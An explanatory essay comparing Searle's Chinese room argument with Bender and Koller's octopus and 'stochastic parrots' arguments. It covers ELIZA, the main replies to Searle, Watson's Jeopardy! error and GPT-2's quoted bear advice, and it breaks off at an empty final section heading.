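# The Chinese room and stochastic parrots: two arguments that machines do not understand, and what they imply for trust

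## What are the two arguments, and what question do they share?

The Chinese room and the stochastic parrot both express the suspicion that a computer can handle language fluently without understanding it. The Chinese room is a thought experiment that the American philosopher John Searle (1932–2025) published in 1980. "Stochastic parrot" is a label for language models, the programs behind today's chatbots. The linguist Emily Bender, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and two co-authors introduced it in 2021. Much of the reasoning behind it comes from a paper Bender wrote a year earlier with the computational linguist Alexander Koller. Both names now come up in discussions of whether to believe a chatbot's output. This is a slightly odd use of Searle's argument, because he was writing about minds, and the machine's answers in his example are as good as a native speaker's.

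In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, Searle (1980) challenged claims about story-understanding programs that Roger Schank and his colleagues had built at Yale. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burned to a crisp, and he storms out without paying. Asked whether he ate the hamburger, readers infer that he did not. Schank's programs could print the same answer because the programmers had supplied a stored outline of what usually happens in restaurants. Supporters concluded that such a machine literally understood the story, and that its program explained how people understand stories too. Searle called this position "strong AI". He did not object to "weak AI", the view that computers are useful tools for studying the mind. Against strong AI, he argued that a person who knows no Chinese could follow a program's rules for Chinese characters by hand and give answers that no native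 speaker could fault, yet still not understand a word. He concluded that running a program cannot be enough for understanding, whether a person or a machine runs it. He added that the argument does not depend on the details of Schank's programs.

The second argument came forty years later, prompted by BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, and OpenAI's GPT-2. Bender (2024) recalls in lecture slides that she kept seeing claims that such models were "understanding" language, argued about it interminably on Twitter, and finally wrote a paper. In *Climbing towards NLU* (NLU stands for natural language understanding), Bender and Koller (2020) argue that a system trained only on the form of language "has a priori no way to learn meaning". They define meaning as a relation between words and something outside language. Text contains only the words, so they conclude that a system can't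 learn this relation from text alone, however much text it receives. They illustrate this with an octopus that taps a telegraph cable. In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) used the same premise in a broader case against ever larger models, which also covered energy use and the biases in text from the web. They wrote that a language model stitches together linguistic forms according to probabilities ("stochastic" means governed by chance) and "without any reference to meaning", and that readers supply the meaning themselves.

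### The vocabulary

Searle's terms come from the philosophy of mind. He uses "syntax" for the shapes of symbols and the rules for handling them, and "semantics" for what the symbols are about. Someone who reads no Greek can put a stack of Greek postcards in alphabetical order using a chart of the letters, because the task requires only syntax. Recognizing that one of the postcards is a birthday greeting requires semantics, so the person sorting them can't tell which one it is. When Searle calls a computer's operations "formal", he means that the computer identifies symbols entirely by shape.

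Intentionality here means being about something, not doing things on purpose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* gives the example of a desire for a piece of chocolate, which is about chocolate, whereas a stomach ache is not about anything. Searle's objection to strong AI is that a program can answer questions about hamburgers with all the right symbols even though nothing in the machine is about hamburgers.

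Bender and Koller take the terms "form" and "meaning" from linguistics. Form is the observable side of language, such as marks on a page, bytes in a file or the movements of a speaker's mouth. They define meaning as the relation between a form and the speaker's communicative intent, which is what the speaker wants to get across. If someone says "Open the window!", the form is a string of sounds and the intent concerns an actual window in the room they share with the listener. Understanding means getting from the sounds to the intent. There are other theories of meaning, and some of the later dispute depends on which theory one holds.

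A symbol is grounded when its connection to the thing it stands for does not run only through other symbols. A child who has bitten into a lemon has grounding for the word "lemon", but a person with only a dictionary in an unknown language does not, because each entry leads only to more words in that language. Bender and Koller take the dictionary point from the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad, who named this the symbol grounding problem in 1990.

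### What a language model does

Given the words "She poured the tea into a", a language model assigns a probability to every possible next word, written P(next word | the words so far). It gives "cup" a high probability, "mug" a lower one, and "piano" almost none. During training, the model does this repeatedly on existing text. Each time, the training procedure compares the model's probabilities with the word that actually came next, then slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, to make that word more probable. To produce text, the program picks a likely word, adds it to the sentence, and predicts again from the longer sentence. In practice, the units are "tokens", which may be words or pieces of words. BERT uses a variant that predicts a missing word from the text on both sides of it.

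Bender and colleagues trace the idea of a language model to Claude Shannon in 1949, and note that working models were already part of speech recognition systems in the early 1980s. Those models usually predicted each word from the five or fewer before it, so their output soon drifted off topic. The newer design, the transformer, uses far more context and can stay on topic for paragraphs. Models also grew, from BERT's 340 million parameters and 16 gigabytes of training text to the 175 billion parameters and 570 gigabytes of GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020. Throughout these changes, the prediction task itself has required only text, and Bender and Koller's argument rests on this.

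Bender and Koller's argument is limited to text-only models, because they define a language model as a system trained only on string prediction. In 2026, people generally use assistants, which are deployed products that contain a language model but have gone through further training, for instance on human ratings of their replies, on images, or on problems with answers that a computer can check. According to the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026), a system that acts as well as talks consists of a model and a "harness", the surrounding code that builds the prompts, calls outside tools such as a web browser, and keeps track of the state of the task. The textbook also notes that "large language model" has become a loose term, which can include systems that process images and tool commands. So even a correct claim about text-only models needs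 further argument before it applies to an assistant. Searle's argument is not limited in this way, because he aimed it at all programs, however they were produced.

### The test that both arguments question

Both disputes go back to a proposal by the mathematician Alan Turing. In 1950 he suggested that people should count a computer as intelligent if it can pass for a human in a typed conversation. The Turing test is appealing because judges compare only outputs, so nobody has to settle what goes on inside the machine. If no judge can tell the machine from the human, the two are behaviourally equivalent, at least in conversation.

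Searle denied that passing the Turing test is enough to show understanding. A person who understands only English could pass it in both English and Chinese by following a rule book for the Chinese. Bender and Koller left open what passing would prove. They expected a system that learns only from form to fail a sufficiently sensitive version of the test, because the conversation would eventually turn to the actual world. They agreed with Searle that a fluent reply is weak evidence of understanding, partly because of how people responded to ELIZA, a chat program from the 1960s.

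### ELIZA

Joseph Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and named it after the heroine of *Pygmalion*, who learns to speak like a lady. Users typed sentences on a typewriter connected to a distant computer, and the program typed replies. Its best-known script imitated a psychotherapist of Carl Rogers's school, who mostly turns the patient's words into questions.

Weizenbaum (1966), in *ELIZA*, explained how the program works so that it would no longer seem magical. The program scans a sentence for keywords. Each keyword has templates for splitting the sentence into pieces, and each template has recipes for building a reply from them. For example, one template matches "you", then any number of words, then "me", so it splits "It seems that you hate me" into "It seems that", "you", "hate" and "me". The recipe inserts the third piece into a stock reply to produce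 "What makes you think I hate you". The same rule would work with "admire" or "owe money to" in place of "hate", because it doesn't depend on what those words mean.

A few refinements made this more convincing than it sounds. Keywords have ranks, so given "I know everybody laughed at me", the program skips "I", picks "everybody", and prints a question about who in particular the user is thinking of. Weizenbaum had noticed that people who say "everybody" usually have someone in mind. If a sentence contains no keyword, the program prints a filler such as "Please go on", or returns to something the user mentioned earlier after the word "my". The largest dictionary he had tried held about 50 keywords.

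If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the psychiatrist says "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes the question has a purpose and credits the psychiatrist with knowledge and insight, rather than concluding that the psychiatrist has never heard of boats. Weizenbaum modeled ELIZA's conversations on a psychiatric interview for this reason, and he was clear that these assumptions were "the speaker's contribution to the conversation". Some people were very hard to convince that no human was typing ELIZA's replies.

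In 1966, Weizenbaum observed that important decisions increasingly depend on computer output, and that the person responsible for interpreting it has to keep judging how far to believe it, much like a person typing to ELIZA. The program had shown how easy it is to create and maintain "the illusion of understanding, hence perhaps of ...". He added, "A certain danger lurks there." The "hence" describes a step that people take, often without noticing, from the impression that a program seems to follow what they are telling it to the conclusion that its opinion is probably worth having. Weizenbaum had therefore connected the question of whether machines understand to the question of whether to believe them fourteen years before Searle's paper. He qualified the connection with "perhaps", which later writers have not always done.

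The remark concerned the project's main subject. Shrager (2024) argues in *ELIZA Reinterpreted* that Weizenbaum wanted a platform for studying how people interpret, and misinterpret, a machine in conversation, and that he never set out to build a chatbot. The subtitle of the 1966 paper supports this, since it calls ELIZA a program "for the study of" communication between man and machine. So do the experiments Weizenbaum sketched there, such as making the program perform worse by controlled amounts to see when people stop finding it credible. Shrager also points to Weizenbaum's first article, "How to make a computer appear intelligent" (1962), which described a program that played a simple board game and had the emphasis on "appear" in its title.

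Weizenbaum's own test of understanding was whether someone can draw valid conclusions from what they are told. ELIZA could not do this, and it discarded nearly everything the user typed. He thought a better program would have to reveal its misunderstandings rather than conceal them, so that people could see the limits of its knowledge.

### Three questions in one

Suppose an AI assistant tells a user that two medicines are safe to take together. We can ask whether the assistant understands what it wrote, whether the answer is correct, and whether the user should act on it. In conversation, people often conflate these questions and may treat "it doesn't really understand" as an answer to all three.

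Searle, and Bender and Koller, wrote mainly about understanding. Reliability is a separate matter. It is how often a system's answers to a stated kind of question are right, and one can often check those answers against the facts without examining how the system works. Searle held that his adding machine understood "exactly nothing", but that did not make its sums less accurate. A pharmacist who fully understands a question can still answer it wrongly. Neither example shows whether a lack of understanding makes errors more likely, or on which questions.

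Whether to act on a machine's output also depends on how much harm an error could do, whether the user can check the answer before anything irreversible happens, and who is responsible for a mistake. An error rate that nobody minds in film recommendations would be alarming in drug doses. Relying on an output means acting on it, whereas trust in the fuller sense treats the source as responsible for what it has asserted. Bender and colleagues object that machine-made text can enter a conversation with no one in that position. In one of their cases, a Palestinian man wrote "good morning" in Arabic on Facebook, automatic translation turned this into "attack them" in Hebrew, and Israeli police arrested him. Anyone who read Arabic could have caught the error, but it could not be detected from the Hebrew words alone.

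## What did Searle argue in 1980, and what did he grant?

Searle tests a theory of the mind by asking what it would be like if his own mind worked the way the theory describes. Schank's account of how people understand stories was a computer program, so Searle imagines carrying out the program himself.

### Inside the room

Searle imagines himself in a locked room. He knows no Chinese, and he isn't confident that he could tell written Chinese from Japanese or from meaningless squiggles. People outside hand him three batches of Chinese writing. The first comes with no instructions. The second comes with rules in English for matching its symbols to those in the first. The third comes with more English rules, which tell him what shapes to hand back when he finds certain shapes in that batch. Nobody explains what any of this is for. The people outside call the first batch a "script", Schank's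 word for the stored outline of a restaurant visit. To them, the second batch is a story, the third is a list of questions about it, the symbols he hands back are the answers, and the English rules are "the program".

The task is harder than copying. Schank's machines could handle both the story of the burned hamburger and a version in which the customer is very pleased with his hamburger and leaves a large tip. The right answer to whether he ate it is no in the first story and yes in the second. With good enough rules, Searle could produce both answers by matching shapes.

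The same people also give him stories and questions in English, which he answers in the ordinary way. After a while he becomes so quick at following the rules, and the programmers so good at writing them, that a reader outside finds his Chinese answers as good as his English ones. The person and the quality of the answers are the same in both languages, but he knows the English story is about a hamburger and has no idea what the Chinese one is about.

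Searle concludes that a computer running the same program understands no more of the Chinese stories than he does, because it has nothing that he lacks. He also concludes that the program can't fully explain how people understand stories, since it can run without any understanding taking place. He admits he hasn't disproved that a program could be part of the explanation, but says nobody has given a reason to believe that it is.

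The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarizes Searle's argument as two premises and a conclusion. If strong AI is true, there is a program for Chinese such that any system running it thereby comes to understand Chinese. Searle could run that program without coming to understand Chinese. Therefore strong AI is false. One counterexample is enough because strong AI is a claim about every system that runs the program, whatever it is made of.

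Some critics told Searle that understanding comes in degrees. He agreed, saying that he understood English best, French less well and German less still, but his argument needed only clear cases of understanding and of not understanding. He said that he understood no Chinese at all, and that the computer understood nothing.

### The 1990 axioms

In *Is the Brain's Mind a Computer Program?*, Searle (1990) restated the argument for readers of *Scientific American*. The room now contains baskets of symbols, and someone outside asks in Chinese what his favorite color is. He follows the rule book and hands back symbols which, unknown to him, say that it is blue but that he also likes green a lot. He then sets out his reasoning as a derivation:

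- Axiom 1: Programs are formal, that is, syntactic.
- Axiom 2: Minds have contents, that is, semantics.
- Axiom 3: Syntax by itself neither amounts to semantics nor is enough to produce it.
- Conclusion 1: Programs by themselves neither amount to minds nor are enough to produce them.

Axiom 1 describes what a program is. Under a typical rule in Turing's early theory of computers, the machine prints a 0, moves one square to the left and erases a 1, and the rule is the same whatever the digits stand for. Searle supports axiom 2 by pointing out that when he thinks about the last presidential election, the words going through his mind are about the election because he attaches meanings to them.

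Searle uses the Chinese room to support axiom 3, but he also writes that this axiom is true by definition "at one level", and later that he takes it as a logical truth. If the axiom is true by definition, the room merely illustrates it, but if the room is the evidence for it, people can reasonably ask how good that evidence is, as most of his critics have.

Searle adds a fourth axiom, that brains cause minds. From this he infers that anything else that causes minds must have causal powers at least equal to those of brains, much as an electric engine must match a gasoline engine's power output to drive a car as fast. He concludes that an artificial brain would need those powers and couldn't get them just by running a program, and that human brains can't produce minds just by running one either. His argument doesn't identify these powers. The philosophers Paul and Patricia Churchland point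 out in *Could a Machine Think?* (1990) that an artificial mind would presumably not need the brain's power to smell bad when rotting. *Scientific American* printed their article alongside Searle's.

### The systems reply

By 1980 Searle had tried the example on a number of AI researchers and collected their replies. Critics who gave the most common reply accepted that the man doesn't understand Chinese, but said he is only part of a system that includes the rule book, the scratch paper and the stock of symbols, and that the whole system does understand. They compared the man to a computer's central processor and said the system could understand stories even if the processor alone did not.

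Searle answers by having the man memorize the rules and symbols and do the calculations in his head, so that he can leave the room and work outdoors. The system now has no parts outside him, and he still understands no Chinese. Some people respond that he would then contain two largely separate subsystems, one for English and one for Chinese. Searle objects that the two are not remotely alike. The English one knows that "hamburgers" refers to hamburgers, while the Chinese one knows only that "squiggle squiggle" is followed by "squoggle squoggle". He argues that the only reason to say the Chinese one understands is that it gives the right outputs, and whether right outputs are enough is the point in dispute. He adds that by this standard his stomach might understand things too, because one can describe digestion as information processing.

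The memorizing move is less decisive than it looks because it assumes that if a man doesn't understand something, nothing inside him does. The philosopher Jack Copeland, one of many critics discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, notes that parts of our brains solve the equations needed to catch a cricket ball, even though most cricketers could not solve them.

Other critics have developed this into the virtual mind reply. They suggest that a running program might create a new agent, distinct from both the operator and the hardware, much as one game console can run two characters with different personalities. The philosopher David Cole points out that if someone asked the room in Chinese "How tall are you?" or "What did you have for breakfast?", the answers would not give Searle's height or breakfast, just as the preference for blue in Searle's own example is not Searle's. If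 anyone understands these questions, it isn't Searle, so his failure to understand them is little evidence that no one does. The program might also answer in Korean, with different memories, and deny knowing any Chinese.

The physicist Roger Penrose finds it very implausible that a disembodied understanding could accompany a person's calculations without affecting that person's own consciousness. Many readers will agree, but Searle set out to prove that no understanding occurs, and implausibility isn't proof. Cole's point, however, is conditional. He gives a reason to doubt that Searle's ignorance settles the matter, but no independent reason to believe that a second mind exists.

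### The robot reply

Researchers at Yale suggested putting the computer inside a robot with a television camera, arms and legs, so that it could do something like seeing, walking and hammering nails. Its symbols would then be connected to the things they stand for.

Searle first notes that anyone who says this has already given up strong AI, because they have added causal relations with the outside world to the program. He then imagines the room inside the robot. Some of the Chinese symbols he receives now come from the camera, and some of those he sends out drive the motors, but he doesn't know this. To him, they are just more symbols to match.

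Whether this answer works depends on what gives a symbol its meaning. Many philosophers at the time were coming to think that causal connections with the world do. This view is called externalism. Roughly, it holds that an internal state represents kiwis if the system uses it to detect kiwis, even if nothing in the system can explain the connection. So to an externalist, it doesn't matter that the man can't tell which symbols come from the camera. Jerry Fodor, a leading defender of computational theories of mind, replied in 1980 that Searle had shown only that a little man in the robot's head was the wrong kind of causal link, which left open whether another kind would work. Fodor also admitted that nobody knew what the right link was. Searle continued to think of meaning as subjective and connected with consciousness, so he and the externalists were applying different tests for meaning.

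His opening point holds either way. Fodor agreed that running the same program as the brain is not enough by itself for having beliefs. The philosopher Tim Crane, who also favors a form of the robot reply, concludes that thinking can't be symbol manipulation alone.

### The brain simulator reply

Suppose instead that the program simulates every neuron firing in the brain of a native Chinese speaker as she reads the story and answers the questions. If we deny that the machine understands, it seems we must also deny that the speaker does.

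Searle finds this reply odd coming from supporters of strong AI, since their view was attractive because it promised to explain the mind without studying the brain. He replaces the symbols with water pipes. Each connection in the plumbing corresponds to a synapse, and the man follows the program to turn the right valves until the Chinese answers come out. Searle thinks that neither the man nor the pipes understand Chinese, because the simulation copies the pattern of the firings but leaves out what the brain's chemistry does. No one expects a computer simulation of a five-alarm fire to burn anything down, and he sees no reason to expect a simulation of understanding to actually understand.

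In the original room, Searle could report that he understood nothing, but his confidence that the water pipes don't understand rests on how strange it seems that plumbing could understand anything. A brain might seem equally unpromising to someone walking around inside it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a harder case. A man called Otto is losing his neurons to a disease, and surgeons replace them one by one with artificial ones. Searle operates these by radio from his room, following a program that makes each behave exactly like the neuron it replaced. Otto goes on talking as before. If he no longer understands anything by the end, it is hard to say when he stopped, or whether he would have noticed. This doesn't prove that a simulated brain understands, but it makes that harder to deny than it seemed with the water pipes.

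The comparison with fires has a similar weakness. An artificial heart pumps real blood, so it would be odd to call it a mere simulation of a heart. The philosopher David Chalmers proposes that a simulation of something is the real thing when being that thing depends only on how its parts are organized. Fires clearly don't meet this condition. Searle and his opponents disagree about whether understanding does.

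In 1990, Searle extended his answer to neural networks, the brain-inspired designs from which today's language models descend. He imagined a "Chinese gym", a hall full of men who speak only English, each doing the work of one unit in the network. None of them understands Chinese, and he saw no way for the group to learn what any of the words mean. He added that a single computer working step by step can carry out any computation that a network performs in parallel, so the man in the original room could do it alone. Churchland and Churchland replied that no neuron understands English either, although a whole brain does. A brain has about 10^11 neurons with about 10^3 connections each, so they calculated that a fair simulation with one person per connection would take some 10^14 people, the populations of more than 10,000 Earths. They thought that such a crowd, faithfully organized and given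 proper inputs, might well be a large, slow brain that thinks. Intuition seems a poor guide here too, because no one has experience with crowds like that.

### The other minds reply

One objection is that our only evidence that other people understand Chinese is their behavior, so if a computer behaves just as well, we must, to be consistent, say that it understands Chinese too.

Searle answers this objection in a few lines. He says the issue is what he attributes to people when he says they understand, not how he knows they do. He argues that it can't be just computation and its output, because the Chinese room shows that those can occur without understanding. This is a good answer to someone who defines understanding as a kind of behavior, but it won't persuade anyone who doubts the Chinese room.

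Searle says we credit apes and dogs with mental states partly because we can't otherwise make sense of what they do, and partly because they have eyes, noses and skin like ours. If a robot behaved like a person over a wide range of situations and we knew nothing more about it, he thinks it would be "rational and indeed irresistible" to attribute mental states to it. Once we learned that a formal program accounted for its behavior, we would stop. So for Searle, knowing how a machine works can override any amount of humanlike behavior. Critics ask how he would judge whether fluent visitors from another planet have minds, since their insides might be quite unlike ours. He allows that Martians might have minds with a different chemistry, but he gives no method for finding out.

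The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds an objection from evolution. Natural selection acts on behavior, so if a creature without understanding could behave identically, it is puzzling that understanding evolved. This seems weaker than the other objections, because understanding may be how brains happen to produce useful behavior, even if another mechanism could have produced it too.

### The luminous room

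Churchland and Churchland challenged axiom 3, that syntax can't be enough for semantics. They agreed with Searle that the room doesn't understand Chinese, and they too rejected the Turing test as sufficient. They also expected programs that manipulate symbols by rule to fail as a route to intelligence, because such programs had done badly at things brains do quickly, such as recognizing objects. But they did not think Searle was entitled to assume axiom 3 in advance. The AI research he was attacking started from the hypothesis that the right arrangement of symbol processing, suitably connected to inputs and outputs, would produce the same mental states that people have, and assuming the axiom meant assuming that this hypothesis was false.

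They built a parallel argument about light. Its premises are that electricity and magnetism are forces, that the essential property of light is luminance, and that forces by themselves neither amount to luminance nor are enough to produce it. The conclusion is that electricity and magnetism are not enough for light. This is false, because light consists of electromagnetic waves, as James Clerk Maxwell suggested in 1864. Yet a critic of the time could have supported the third premise by having a man pump a magnet up and down in a dark room. By Maxwell's theory he would be producing electromagnetic waves, but the room would stay pitch-black.

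The waves are there, but the man moves the magnet too slowly by a factor of about 10^15, so they are far too long and far too weak for human eyes to see. The critic wrongly treats what people can see or imagine as a test of what light could be. The Churchlands think Searle makes the same mistake about meaning, which people understand about as well as the critic understood light.

Searle replied that the analogy fails. The theory of light is about physical causes, whereas symbols, considered purely as symbols, have no physical powers beyond bringing about the next step of the program when a machine runs it. Further research on 0s and 1s will not uncover hidden properties, because their only relevant properties are abstract and already known. He also imagined that the man in the room gets bored and treats the Chinese symbols as chess moves, while someone looking through the window reads them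 as stock-market predictions. If the symbols had a meaning of their own, one of these readings could be correct and the others wrong, but he thought there was no fact about which was correct.

His critics answer that a program running on a machine is more than syntax. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a parody by Chalmers, in which recipes are syntactic, syntax is not enough for crumbliness, cakes are crumbly, and so following a recipe is not enough to make a cake. Searle had already objected that if his opponents mean the physical machine, they have abandoned strong AI, because its supporters hold that the hardware doesn't matter. The philosopher Daniel Dennett defends a position in between, that what matters might be the pattern of cause and effect a program imposes on whatever hardware runs it. That pattern doesn't depend on any particular material, and it has effects that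 a program that isn't running does not.

The chess example is harder to dismiss, because the same pattern inside the machine might fit more than one subject, which is a problem for anyone who thinks the pattern settles what the symbols are about. An externalist can answer that the symbols are about hamburgers if they have the right causal connections to hamburgers, but then their meaning depends partly on something besides the program. The luminous room shows that axiom 3 needs an argument, and that failing to imagine the alternative isn't one, but it doesn't show that the axiom is false, and the Churchlands allowed that it might be true. Maxwell also had a worked-out theory linking electromagnetic waves to light, whereas the Churchlands conceded that no one yet knew how the brain produces meaning.

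### Where philosophers stand

There is still no consensus on whether the argument is sound, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, whose entry postdates Searle's death. It quotes Julian Baggini, who wrote in 2009 that many would say functionalism, the theory that mental states are defined by what they do, never recovered from the Chinese room. It also quotes Dennett, who in 2013 called the Chinese room "clearly a fallacious and misleading argument".

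The disagreement is narrower than those two remarks suggest. Many critics accept that the man doesn't understand Chinese, and several accept that a program alone would not be enough for understanding, but they dispute what follows from this. Larry Hauser, a self-described critic, writes in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* that even sympathizers mostly accept Searle's negative claims but not his biological theory of the mind.

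Hauser also finds "strong AI" ambiguous. Sometimes it means that thinking is nothing more than computation, and sometimes that computers really do think. An argument against the first claim doesn't refute the second, because thinking might require something beyond computation that computers also have.

Searle granted in 1990 that he had not tried to prove that a computer cannot think. He said that brains are computers in a trivial sense. He also saw no logical reason why a computer couldn't give off consciousness as it gives off heat and a humming noise, although he considered the idea scientifically "out of the question". If the Chinese room argument succeeds, it shows that a program doesn't guarantee understanding. His stronger claim, that a computer's understanding is zero, also relies on a judgment about biology.

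### What Searle granted

Searle conceded a good deal to his opponents, starting with performance. The man's Chinese answers are "absolutely indistinguishable" from a native speaker's, and Searle placed no limit on how good a program's output might become. He also rejected the argument that computers may handle arithmetic but will never fall in love or have a sense of humor. AI researchers complain that critics who argue this way change their standard whenever a program meets it, and Searle agreed. He saw no difficulty in simulating any of these things, but he thought a simulation of arithmetic falls short of thought for the same reason a simulation of love does.

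He also accepted weak AI, at least for the purposes of the 1980 paper, and later said that computer models of the mind are useful in the same way as models of the weather or the economy. He thought that machines can obviously think, because he considered human beings to be machines. He regarded whether someone could build a thinking machine out of silicon chips or vacuum tubes as an open empirical question.

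Searle makes the same concession about his desk adding machine, which he says "has calculating capacities, but no intentionality", and he uses it to argue against inferring minds from behavior. Everyone already accepts that this machine can do something people do by thinking, without having thoughts about numbers. With the Chinese room, Searle asks readers to accept that a system could likewise use an entire language without understanding it. That is a much larger step, and someone who agrees with him about the adding machine could still refuse to take it.

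Searle makes a less familiar concession in the second note to the 1980 paper. He says that "understanding" implies both having the relevant mental states and those states being true, valid or successful. Someone who reads about the burned hamburger and decides that the customer enjoyed it has thoughts about the story, but we would say he had misunderstood it. Searle sets truth and success aside and discusses only whether the states exist, so when he denies that the room understands, he isn't denying that its answers are correct.

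### Watson

In 2011, after IBM's Watson beat human champions at the television quiz *Jeopardy!*, Searle applied his argument to it in the *Wall Street Journal*. A blog post by Warthen, *Just FYI*, reproduces the headline, "Watson Doesn't Know It Won on 'Jeopardy!'", and the line beneath it, which described Watson as an ingenious program and "not a computer that can think". Searle again used the example of the locked room and the boxes of Chinese symbols. He accepted that Watson had won but argued that it did not know it had.

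Watson made one famous mistake. According to The New Atlantis (2011), the category was "U.S. Cities", and the clue asked for a city whose largest airport is named for a World War II hero and whose second largest is named for a World War II battle. Both human players answered Chicago, but Watson answered Toronto, and the audience gasped. The magazine attributed the error to the lack of a strong, specific association between Chicago and anything in the clue or category. It added that anyone who knows Toronto's airports will know that the city isn't in the United States.

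Searle's argument gave no reason to expect this, so it isn't evidence for his conclusion. The man in the Chinese room would have answered Chicago, because Searle stipulated that the man's answers would be as good as a native speaker's.

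## What did Bender, Koller and the authors of the parrots paper argue?

Searle assumed that his room gave perfect answers. Bender and Koller instead ask what any learner could learn from a language model's training data, and predict that a system trained only on text will eventually give answers that reveal its lack of understanding.

### Meaning as a relation

Bender and Koller define meaning as a relation M ⊆ E × I, where E is the set of expressions in a language, such as words and sentences, and I is the set of things people might intend to get across. Of all the possible pairings of an expression with an intent, M contains only the pairs (e, i) in which a speaker can use e to convey i. This excludes most pairings, such as "Open the window!" with a wish to know the time. They define understanding as recovering i from e.

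One expression can belong to many pairs. "It's cold in here" can report a temperature, ask someone to shut a window, or complain about the landlord. Linguists call the meaning that stays the same across these uses the conventional or standing meaning. A language such as English supplies a second relation, C ⊆ E × S, which pairs expressions with their standing meanings s. Theories differ on what a standing meaning is, but the argument requires only that it have an interpretation, such as a way of testing a sentence for truth against a model of the world. So C, like M, connects language to something outside language.

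In a conversation, the speaker has an intent and picks an expression whose standing meaning suits it. The listener works out the standing meaning, then uses knowledge of the situation and guesses about the speaker's state of mind to infer the intent, which can be far from the standing meaning. In an example the paper takes from the psychologist Herbert Clark, a photographer asks someone to "do a Napoleon" for the camera. Most listeners understand this as a request to put a hand inside their coat, though dictionaries don't list that as a meaning of "Napoleon".

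Text contains the expressions but not the intents or the standing meanings, so Bender and Koller conclude that it doesn't provide enough signal for anyone to learn either M or C. Because this claim is about the evidence, it is supposed to hold for every learning method and model size. They also warn against confusing a speaker's intent with the truth. Speakers lie and make mistakes, so a listener who understands a sentence fully may still not know whether it is true.

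### The octopus

A and B, who both speak English, are each alone on a separate island, where earlier visitors left telegraphs joined by an underwater cable. They type messages to each other. O, a hyper-intelligent deep-sea octopus, taps the cable. He knows no English and can't see the islands, but he is very good at finding statistical patterns, and eventually he can predict B's replies to A with great accuracy. He notices that certain words occur in similar contexts and may guess that they are more or less interchangeable. But if someone put a coconut and a rope in front of him, he couldn't pick out the one called "coconut". One day he gets lonely, cuts the cable, and starts answering A himself, pretending to be B.

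O may well get away with it at first. A and B have mostly exchanged trivial notes about their days to keep each other company, so a reply only has to fit the conversation so far. Bender and Koller accept that O could write new sentences that do this.

Then A invents a coconut catapult. She sends B detailed instructions for building one and asks for suggestions. O doesn't know what "rope" and "coconut" refer to, so he couldn't build it even if he had the materials. But he has seen how B responded to similarly worded messages about mangoes and nails, so he answers "Cool idea, great job!" A may be happy with this, but only because she supplies the meaning herself. She assumes that whoever writes English sentences has something to say, and she believes B wrote this one, so she works out what B would have meant. Weizenbaum's patient does the same for the psychiatrist who asks about boats.

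Finally, an angry bear chases A. She grabs a couple of sticks and asks B how to make a weapon out of them. This time praise isn't enough, because a useful answer has to connect the words to actual sticks and an actual bear, and O can't do that. O would fail the Turing test here if A survived long enough to notice.

At each stage, a good reply depends more on things outside the conversation, though the sentences don't get any harder. The story therefore predicts that a text-only system should fail in new situations where someone has to act on the reply. It is less clear that a lack of meaning would explain the failure with the bear. Bender and Koller acknowledge that the task also calls for reasoning and creative problem solving, and a telegraph operator who understood every word of A's message might not know how to fight a bear with two sticks.

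In an appendix, Bender and Koller gave O's part to the 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2. In December 2019 they asked it to continue a passage in which Robinson cries out that a bear is chasing him and that he has only some sticks, and a survivalist begins to tell him what to do. They printed the first five continuations. One advised Robinson to punch the bear, run to the store, wait there until the bear left, and then give her all the sticks. Another told him to go back to civilization and take his gun. The third recommended holding the sticks over his head, which would stop his heart and with it his fear. The fourth offered the hashtag "#YouCanDoIt" and turned into a news item about wildlife officers. The fifth suggested strapping the sticks to his chest and running away.

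None of this would have helped A. Bender and Koller observe that GPT-2 had learned which activities tend to occur in text near bears and sticks, and they think its advice was useless because it didn't know what the words meant. The outputs fit that explanation, but they would also fit a model that was too small or poorly trained, and five continuations of one prompt aren't enough to tell which is right. The wording also mattered a good deal. Of the characters Bender and Koller tried as the adviser, Robinson and the survivalist gave the best results, while Crocodile Dundee's advice was to hug the bear and die. A second appendix uses the same format for simple sums.

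### Java programs and photographs of dogs

The octopus needs ingenuity as well as English, so Bender and Koller add two narrower thought experiments that test only whether a learner has connected forms to their meanings.

A Java program has an unusually clear meaning. When a computer runs it, each input produces an output, so we can treat the program's meaning as the function from inputs to outputs. Suppose someone trains a language model on all the well-formed Java code on GitHub, a site where programmers share their work. The model gets only the code, with no sample inputs and outputs and no way to run anything. The trainer then asks it to execute a program and give the correct output.

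In the other experiment, a system trains on English text and a very large collection of photographs, with no captions or anything else connecting the two. The examiner then shows it a picture and asks how many of the dogs are jumping, or says that Kim saw the picture and exclaimed "What a cute dog!" and asks what is cute. The right answer to the first question is a number, and the right answer to the second is a region of the photograph.

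Bender and Koller call both tests "ridiculous" and say it seems patently unfair to set them. The unfairness is their point, because anyone who knows what Java means can execute it, and anyone who knows English can answer questions about a picture. If the tests are unfair to a system that has seen only form, then form has not taught it the meaning.

The photograph test makes the point better than the Java test. A person who had read a library about dogs but never seen a dog or a picture of one would at least have trouble with the photographs. With Java, the output is a string of symbols, and a good deal of writing about programs includes what they print. The paper stipulates that the training data excludes such writing, but it is common in the web text that real models train on.

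### How children learn

According to Bender and Koller, research on language acquisition doesn't support the claim by some defenders of language models that children learn a language just by hearing it. Dutch children who chose to watch German television did not learn German from it. Infants learning English could pick up Mandarin sound distinctions from brief sessions with a Mandarin speaker, but not from Mandarin television or radio.

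Learning words seems to depend on joint attention, in which the child and the adult attend to the same thing and both know it. In one experiment, toddlers of 18 to 20 months learned a new word from someone who was looking at the object with them, but not from someone speaking behind a screen. Other studies found larger vocabularies in toddlers whose caregivers named whatever the child was already attending to.

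These findings are good evidence against the claim about children but weaker evidence about machines, because a method that fails for a toddler might work for a learner with a different design and far more language than any child hears. Bender and Koller say only that we "should not expect" machines to learn meaning from form alone if children don't. That is a reasonable starting expectation, but it is a weaker claim than the one they argue for elsewhere in the paper, that such learning is impossible.

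### What would count as more than text

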